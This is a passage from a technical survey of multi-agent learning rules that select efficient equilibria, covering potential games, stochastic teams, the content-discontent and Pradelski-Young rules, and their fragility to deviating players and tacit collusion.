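The best outcome is 5, when both players choose 0. But if the first player starts at 4, the second player's best response is −4, and then neither gains by moving alone, even though both get only 1.8. If the first player moves from 4 to 3.9, the last term improves by about 0.08 but |x + y| rises by 0.1, so the players have to move towards zero together to do better.

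Their remedy is an algorithm called minorization-maximization. At each step, a coordinator replaces the potential with a simpler function that never exceeds it and equals it at the current profile. All players then move to the maximiser of this simpler function. The potential cannot fall, because its new value is at least the simpler function's maximum, which is at least the potential's old value.

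In the example, one possible substitute is the potential minus 0.1 times the squared distance from the current profile. Starting at (4, −4), the players halve their distance from the optimum at each step, moving to (2, −2) and then to (1, −1). Krishnan K.S. and colleagues prove that their method reaches the potential maximiser exponentially fast, even when payoffs have kinks.

The result covers games in which each player's payoff combines a share of a common benefit with a private cost or reward. Adding a small term to the common benefit gives the potential a unique maximiser, which is an approximate equilibrium of the original game. If the common benefit has no kinks, every equilibrium maximises the potential, and best response and gradient ascent also find the maximiser.

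The method therefore helps with kinks in a concave potential, which has no separate peaks. The proof does not extend to the climbing game or the game that pays 1 or w. If players have private costs, the potential maximiser may also differ from the welfare optimum, as in the minimum-effort game.

### Games with changing states

So far, the players have faced the same payoffs in every round. In a stochastic team, they still have identical payoffs, but their actions also affect which situation, or state, they face next. An action with a low payoff now may lead to a better state.

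Suppose two partners use an old machine that pays each of them 1 per round. If both stop work to install a new machine, they get nothing that round and 6 each in the next. The new machine then wears out and they return to the old one. If only one stops, neither gets anything that round and they keep the old machine. A payoff in the next round counts half as much as the same payoff now.

Always using the old machine is then worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, and installing a new one whenever they can is worth 4. The payoffs that matter for the current choice depend on what the partners expect to do later:

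| Current choice | If they expect to keep using the old machine | If they expect to install new ones |
|---|---|---|
| Both work | 2 | 3 |
| Both install | 3.5 | 4 |
| Only one installs | 1 | 2 |

Each column describes a coordination game with two equilibria, so the partners can get stuck with the old machine. The game's payoffs also change as the partners learn.

Donmez, Unlu and Sayin (2023), in *Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams*, note that existing versions of fictitious play and gradient ascent for stochastic teams are guaranteed only to reach some equilibrium, which may be inefficient. Their method combines log-linear learning with Q-learning. Each player keeps an estimate of the total present and future value of every combination of actions in every state. Each round has three steps.

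1. The players who may revise choose actions by log-linear learning, with these estimates as payoffs. The others repeat the action they last used in that state.
2. Everyone observes the payoff and the next state.
3. Each player moves the estimate for the actions just used towards the payoff received plus the discounted value of the next state, based on how the group has played there before.

The estimates change more and more slowly, so log-linear learning has time to adapt to them. An earlier version, in *Episodic Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams* (2022), holds the estimates fixed for whole episodes, so players have to coordinate the timing of their updates.

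Donmez and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the values of the best joint strategy, up to an error that depends on the version of the method. If one player revises at a time and the group's strategy in each state is taken to be its most frequent combination of actions, the error vanishes, even at a fixed level of noise. If the group's strategy is its average play, mistakes included, the loss in value is at most

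$$\frac{1+\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot\frac{\ln m}{\beta},$$

where m is the number of action profiles and γ is the weight on the next round's payoff. Allowing players to revise independently adds a further error, which shrinks as revisions become rarer.

The bound for average play can be very loose. Donmez and colleagues simulated three players with two actions each in three states, with γ = 0.6, β = 20 and values between 0 and 1. The bound on the loss is then 1.04, which is more than the whole range of values. Yet in ten runs of a million rounds, all four versions of the method came close to the best values.

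The theorem assumes that the players keep visiting every state, whatever fixed strategy they follow. In the machine example, this means that new machines must sometimes arrive by chance even if the partners never install one. The theorem also assumes that players observe everyone's actions. It gives no bound on how long learning takes.

The result does not extend to all games that have a potential in each state. Adding the value of future states can destroy the potential, and maximising a potential does not always maximise the players' future payoffs. Donmez and colleagues extend the result to games where one player controls which state comes next and that player's payoff is a potential for each state. Play then approaches the best outcome for that player, which may not be best for the group.

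### Anticipating how others learn

Another approach changes gradient ascent so that players consider how their current behaviour will affect what others learn. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) study one such rule, Meta-MAPG, in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*. It adds two corrections to ordinary gradient ascent, one for the effect of a player's current behaviour on its own later learning and one for the effect on the others' learning.

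They tested the new rule in a stag hunt and a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the players' interests are only partly aligned. In the stag hunt, a hunter who hunts stag more often gives the partner a reason to do the same, and the second correction takes this into account. Ordinary gradient ascent reached stag-stag from 27.0 per cent of the 441 starting points on a grid, and the new rule did so from 42.6 per cent. A stronger correction raised the share to 62.8 per cent.

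Most of the gain comes from correcting for the other players' learning. In the stag hunt, this correction alone did as well as the full rule, while the correction for a player's own learning made no difference. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, ordinary gradient ascent led to cooperation in 8 per cent of runs, the correction for others' learning alone in 32 per cent, and both corrections together in 37 per cent.

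The correction does not disappear at an equilibrium, so it can keep players slightly away from it. Shcherbinin and colleagues propose using the correction at first and then phasing it out. They prove that players who are close enough to a stable equilibrium by then will converge to it. They also prove that the correction enlarges the area around an equilibrium from which convergence is guaranteed, but only if the correction points towards the equilibrium when players are near it. They cannot ensure this in general.

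The evidence from neural networks is weak. In a cooperative cooking game, the typical run ended with a score of zero under every rule. The rule that corrects for other players' learning had the highest average score, but one of its 25 runs accounted for nearly all of it.

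## Can players learn the best outcome when the potential does not point to it?

The nonstrategic part of payoffs can determine which profile is best for the group, but it has no effect on log-linear learning. One remedy is to change the payoffs. Another is to keep them and have players respond to their current payoffs as well as to how much they could gain by switching.

*Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (Marden, Young and Pao, 2011) presents such a rule, designed with wind farms in mind. Each turbine slows the wind for the turbines behind it, so settings that are best for one turbine can lower the farm's total output. Setting each turbine's payoff to its marginal contribution would align the potential with total power, but calculating that contribution requires a model of the airflow that engineers lack. The rule works without this model because each turbine uses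 only its own past settings and its own power output, which makes the rule "completely uncoupled".

### The content-discontent rule

Payoffs are scaled to be at least 0 and below 1. Each player remembers a baseline action and a baseline payoff, and is either content or discontent. All players move at once, and each round has three steps.

1. A content player repeats the baseline action, except with the small probability ε^c, when they try another action at random. A discontent player chooses at random among all their actions.
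2. Each player receives a payoff u.
3. A content player who repeated the baseline action and received the baseline payoff stays content. Any other player adopts the latest action and payoff as the new baseline, and becomes or stays content with probability ε^(1−u). Otherwise the player is discontent.

The constant c is at least the number of players, n, so experiments are very rare. With ε = 0.01, a player accepts a payoff of 1/2 in 10 per cent of cases and a payoff of 0 in 1 per cent. Acceptance depends on the level of the payoff, so a player may reject the result and start searching even if the experiment raised their payoff.

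### Why the sum of payoffs decides

When all players are content and their baseline payoffs match what they receive, nothing changes until somebody experiments. The experiment changes other players' payoffs, and those players usually become discontent. They try random actions, which disturb more players, until everyone is searching. One experiment is enough to start this at any profile, so all profiles are about equally hard to leave.

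The profiles differ in how easily players settle on them. If searching players happen to play profile a, they all accept it with probability

$$\prod_i \varepsilon^{\,1-u_i(a)} = \varepsilon^{\,n-W(a)}.$$

Multiplying the players' probabilities adds their payoffs in the exponent, so players who never see one another's payoffs can still maximise the sum. In the long run, a profile whose welfare is D below the maximum is roughly ε^D times as likely as the best profile. As ε goes to zero, only welfare maximisers remain stochastically stable. Log-linear learning gives the same kind of formula, with the potential in place of welfare and β = ln(1/ε).

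Marden and colleagues illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma.

| Profile | Payoffs | Probability that both accept | With ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1/2 and 1/2 | ε | 1% |
| One defects | 2/3 for the defector, 0 for the cooperator | ε^(4/3) | 0.2% |
| Both defect | 1/3 and 1/3 | ε^(4/3) | 0.2% |

The only stochastically stable profile is mutual cooperation, which is not an equilibrium. Either player could get 2/3 by defecting, but both cooperate because they follow the rule. In a repeated game, people can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish defectors, but these players cannot do that because they cannot see what the others do.

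### When discontent cannot spread

The theorem requires the game to be interdependent, meaning that at every action profile, any group that leaves out at least one player can change some outsider's payoff by changing its own actions. Games without payoff ties always meet this condition. A game with many ties can also meet it, as when drivers on separate routes don't affect one another but could switch to the same road.

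Marden and colleagues show how learning can otherwise fail to select the best outcome. The first player gets 1/2 from A and 1/4 from B, whatever the second player does. The second gets 1/4 if both choose A, 3/4 if both choose B, and 0 if they differ. Welfare is highest at B-B, but A-A is stochastically stable, with three-quarters of that welfare. The second player's experimentation never changes the first player's payoff, so it gives the first player no reason to switch to B.

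The stag hunt from the first section fails the condition too, because a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the partner does. Suppose we divide its payoffs by 5 to bring them below 1, and both hunters start with hare. If one experiments with stag, they get nothing and start searching, but their partner's payoff doesn't change, so the partner keeps hunting hare. The searcher accepts hare with probability ε^0.4 and hunting stag alone with probability ε, so they nearly always return to hare. At stag-stag, a single experiment starts both hunters searching. Comparing the least-resistance trees shows that hare-hare is still the only stochastically stable profile.

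A small change in payoffs would reverse this. If a hare hunter got 3.1 when the partner hunted stag, perhaps because more hares were left, each hunter could always change the other's payoff by switching prey. The theorem would then apply, and the rule would select stag-stag.

Messages can replace such disturbances. Anup Menon and John Baras extended the rule by letting players tell one another whether they are content, as Kiremitci and Sayin (2026) report in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks*. The game then does not need to be interdependent, as long as payoff effects and messages together connect all the players.

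### Choosing only among equilibria

A designer may prefer the best equilibrium to the best profile if players might leave a profile that is not an equilibrium. Pradelski and Young's rule selects the best equilibrium by making equilibria harder to leave.

A content player tries a new action with probability ε. If the new action gives a higher payoff, the player adopts it with probability ε^G, where G is smaller for larger gains. Otherwise, the player returns to the old action. A content player whose payoff changes because of another player becomes "hopeful" or "watchful", and becomes discontent only if the payoff is below the baseline for two rounds in a row. A discontent player tries random actions and accepts a payoff u with probability ε^F(u), where F falls as u rises.

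At an equilibrium, no player gains by experimenting alone, so it takes at least two experiments to move the players away, which has a probability of order ε². Away from equilibrium, a single profitable experiment is enough, with a probability of order ε^(1+G). Pradelski and Young keep G below 1/2 and F below 1/(2n), so differences in welfare can never outweigh this difference in stability.

Let S(a) be the most that any player could gain by switching alone from profile a. If F and G are straight lines with slopes −f and −g, and the game is interdependent, Pradelski and Young prove that the stochastically stable profiles maximise

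- W(a) among the pure equilibria, if there are any
- f W(a) − g S(a) among all profiles, if there are none.

The second case trades welfare against the temptation to deviate, as in their example of a game without a pure equilibrium.

| Actions | Payoffs | Welfare W | Largest gain from deviating S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 30 and 30 | 60 | 10 |
| A and B | 0 and 40 | 40 | 10 |
| B and A | 24 and 23 | 47 | 6 |
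| B and B | 10 and 20 | 30 | 3 |

If g is less than 3.25 times f, the rule selects A-A, which has the highest welfare. If g is more than about 5.7 times f, it selects B-B, where players are least tempted to deviate. Between these thresholds, it selects the profile where the first player chooses B and the second chooses A.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this rule and log-linear learning both lead to mutual defection, the only equilibrium. The two rules differ when there are several equilibria. Pradelski and Young give a coordination game in which both players get 40 at A-A and 50 at B-B. If their choices differ, the player who chose A gets 30 and the other gets 10. A player who deviates alone from A-A loses 30, while one who deviates alone from B-B loses 20. Log-linear learning therefore selects A-A, but Pradelski and Young's rule selects B-B.

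### Slow learning and exact payoffs

Both theorems apply in the limit as noise vanishes, where waiting times can be enormous. In Marden and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma with c = 2 and ε = 0.01, the players change profile about once in 5,000 rounds but cooperate only a little over half the time. To cooperate about 90 per cent of the time, they need an ε of roughly 0.00005, at which each player experiments about once in 400 million rounds.

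The result is worse for the coordination game with the settings that Pradelski and Young use to illustrate it. Searching players are ε^(−0.02) times as likely to settle on B-B as on A-A. With ε = 0.01, B-B is only about 10 per cent more likely. For B-B to be nine times as likely, ε would have to be around 10⁻⁴⁸. A steeper F would increase the advantage of B-B, but the upper limit on F restricts how steep it can be.

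Pradelski and Young accept that their method of proof implies very long waits. They point out that this problem is general, because other researchers have shown that uncoupled rules can need exponentially many rounds to reach an equilibrium or an efficient outcome in large games. They suggest that more frequent experiments might lead quickly to an approximate equilibrium in some games, but leave this as an open problem. They don't claim that people learn this way. The rule doesn't have to describe human behaviour, because engineers can program it into a system.

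Measurement is another difficulty for physical systems. Under Marden and colleagues' rule, a content player reacts to any change from its baseline payoff. Marden and colleagues assume that the wind is steady, but in real wind a gust could make a turbine discontent even though no other turbine had changed its setting.

### When one player departs from the rule

In *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, Shah and Marden (2026) asked what happens when all but one player follow the content-discontent rule. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 0.5 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0.8 and the cooperator gets 0. When both players follow the rule, they learn to cooperate, and welfare is 1.

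A player who acts at random keeps changing the others' payoffs, so in the long run everyone else is discontent and all profiles are equally common. In this game, average welfare falls to 0.75. A stubborn player, who always takes the same action, can also lower welfare. If one player always cooperates, as the optimum requires, the other is in effect learning alone and settles on defection. Welfare is then 0.8.

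With three players, one stubborn player can prevent the other two from doing what is best for themselves. In Shah and Marden's example, the third player always chooses B, and the other two have these payoffs:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs of players 1 and 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 and 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A | B | 0 and 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | A | 0.1 and 0 | 0.1 |
| B | B | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.2 |

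The full game is interdependent, but once the third player's action is fixed, player 1's payoff no longer depends on player 2. Player 1 settles on B for a payoff of 0.1, which makes player 2 lose a payoff of 0.9.

No other completely uncoupled rule can avoid this in every game. Suppose player 2's payoff of 0.9 were 0 instead. Player 1 should choose A in the original game but B in this one. But player 1 receives 0 from A and 0.1 from B in both games. A rule that uses only player 1's own actions and payoffs cannot distinguish the two games, so it must fail in at least one.

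A self-interested player can do more than disrupt the outcome. Shah and Marden add a parameter b, between 0 and 1, so that a player accepts a payoff with probability ε^(b(1−u)). If player j uses $b_j$ while everyone else uses b, the long-run outcome maximises

$$\sum_{i \ne j} u_i(a) + \frac{b_j}{b}\,u_j(a).$$

A player with a higher b is pickier about low payoffs, so their payoff counts for more. If player 1 in the prisoner's dilemma uses b = 1 and player 2 uses b = 1/2, player 1's payoff counts double. Mutual cooperation then has a weighted total of 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, but the outcome where only player 1 defects has a higher total of 0 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so player 1 ends up with 0.8 and player 2 with nothing.

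If everyone already uses the maximum, b = 1, this trick no longer works, but player 1 can switch to a rule that quickly makes them discontent with any payoff below their highest possible one. In Shah and Marden's example with ε = 0.01, player 1 would become discontent after about 3 rounds of mutual cooperation, but only after about 840 rounds of exploiting player 2. Each time player 1 becomes discontent, the search restarts. As noise vanishes, the players spend nearly all their time at the outcome with the highest payoff for player 1.

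Shah and Marden prove that every completely uncoupled rule that reliably maximises welfare gives some player in some game a reason to depart from it. That player can follow the rule exactly but feed it false payoffs. The other players can't see the true payoffs, so the group maximises a sum that includes the false ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose player 1 leaves 0 unchanged but replaces 0.2 with 0.01, 0.5 with 0.02 and 0.8 with 0.9. The total payoff then appears to be 0.52 if both players cooperate and 0.9 if only player 1 defects.

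If both players distort their payoffs this way, the group appears to do best when exactly one of them defects. Under the content-discontent rule, each player is by symmetry the defector half the time and gets 0.4 on average. Each would get 0.5 if both were honest, but distorting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, so the choice of whether to be honest is another prisoner's dilemma.

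These results matter less if one engineer controls all the players and can keep them from failing, and more if the players have different owners. Shah and Marden suggest that robust rules may need communication or coordination, since players who see only their own payoffs cannot detect a player who deviates.

### Changing states and short messages

*Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) extends these rules to stochastic games, which have changing states like the stochastic teams of the previous section but allow the players' payoffs to differ. As in Donmez and colleagues' method for teams, the players apply a learning rule to estimates of present and future value. Log-linear learning selects a potential maximiser if the stochastic game has a potential, Pradelski and Young's rule selects the equilibrium with the highest total payoff,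 and the content-discontent rule selects the best joint strategy whether or not it is an equilibrium.

This was tested in a two-stage stag hunt where hunters who stay with the stag for both stages get 3.75 each, while two hare hunters split a reward of 2. In 100 runs of 10,000 updates, log-linear learning moved towards hunting hare, and the content-discontent rule moved towards hunting the stag.

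The extension requires more information than the original rules, because players must now observe everyone's actions. The two welfare-seeking rules also require the game to be interdependent in every state and at every stage. Zhang and colleagues prove what happens in the long run but give no bound on how long it takes.

In *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026) let players broadcast one-bit signals and obtain a finite-time guarantee. In each exploration phase, every player picks a strategy at random, follows it except for occasional random actions, and estimates both its value and the value of the best reply. A player whose strategy falls short of the best reply by more than a fixed tolerance broadcasts "discontent". Otherwise, the player broadcasts "content" with a probability that rises with the estimated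 value. The probability that all players broadcast "content" is the product of their individual probabilities, and it is highest at the approximate equilibrium with the highest welfare. Each player counts how often each of their own strategies was played when everyone broadcast "content", and eventually commits to the one with the highest count.

The tolerance determines how far the players may depart from equilibrium. In Shah and Marden's prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 0.3 by defecting from mutual cooperation. If the tolerance is above 0.3, the players can approve mutual cooperation and will select it. If it is below 0.2, they can approve only mutual defection.

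A designer can also choose what counts as welfare. Kiremitci and colleagues allow any weighted sum of increasing functions of the players' payoffs. Maximising the sum of the payoffs' logarithms maximises their product, which favours more equal outcomes. Payoffs of 0.9 and 0.1 have a higher sum than two payoffs of 0.45, but a lower product (0.09 compared with about 0.20). For games without changing states, Yang and Wu published a different rule in 2025 that selects the equilibrium that is best for the worst-off player, after a transformation of the payoffs.

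The guarantee is about regret, which is the total welfare lost compared with playing the best approximate equilibrium from the start. Expected regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, apart from a term due to the random actions within phases. However, players must find the best joint strategy by random trial. With two actions and ten states, each player has 1,024 strategies, so two players have more than a million joint strategies.

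These methods also differ in what the players must know and exchange.

| Method | Each player observes | Players send | What is maximised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marden and colleagues | Own actions and payoffs | Nothing | Sum of payoffs |
| Pradelski and Young | Own actions and payoffs | Nothing | Sum of payoffs among pure equilibria, if any exist |
| Zhang and colleagues | The state, own payoffs and everyone's actions | Nothing | Potential or sum of payoffs, depending on the rule |
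| Kiremitci and colleagues | The state, own actions and payoffs | One bit per exploration phase to everyone | Chosen welfare among approximate equilibria |
| Kiremitci and Sayin | Own actions and payoffs | Tables of recent signals to current neighbours | Sum or product of payoffs among approximate equilibria |

The last method is for repeated games on networks where links can fail or change, so a player may not hear from everyone. Players pass on time-stamped tables of the signals they know of, which show whether each player was content or discontent. They treat conflicting entries as missing and take a majority vote over their stored tables to decide whether everyone was content in an earlier phase. If the network always stays connected, a table covering n − 1 phases is long enough for the signals to reach everyone. Kiremitci and Sayin prove a regret bound of the same logarithmic form.

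Players can send dishonest signals. Kiremitci and colleagues note that a player can increase their own weight in the welfare function by changing a parameter in the signalling rule. A player could also signal contentment only at their favourite outcome, so that no other outcome would receive unanimous approval.

### Good for the players, bad for outsiders

All these rules count only the players' payoffs, and other people may be harmed. Suppose the market is the one in the first section, where the price is 12 minus total output, and each of the two firms can produce 3 or 4 units.

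| Outputs | Price | Profits | Potential | Joint profit | Consumers' gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 18 and 18 | 45 | 36 | 18 | 54 |
| 3 and 4 | 5 | 15 and 20 | 47 | 35 | 24.5 | 59.5 |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 | 48 | 32 | 32 | 64 |

The firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Log-linear learning and Pradelski and Young's rule lead to outputs of 4 and 4, the only equilibrium. The content-discontent rule leads to 3 and 3, as a cartel would choose, although neither firm sees the other's output or sends any message. Reaching that outcome would take extremely long here, because joint profit is only slightly higher at 3 and 3 than when one firm produces 4. If we divide profits by 25 to bring them below 1, ε has to be around 10⁻³¹ for the firms to spend 90 per cent of their time at 3 and 3.

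At 3 and 3, the firms are better off by 4 in total, but consumers lose 14. In this market, the potential ranks the outcomes in the same order as the total gain, and the sum of the players' payoffs reverses that order.
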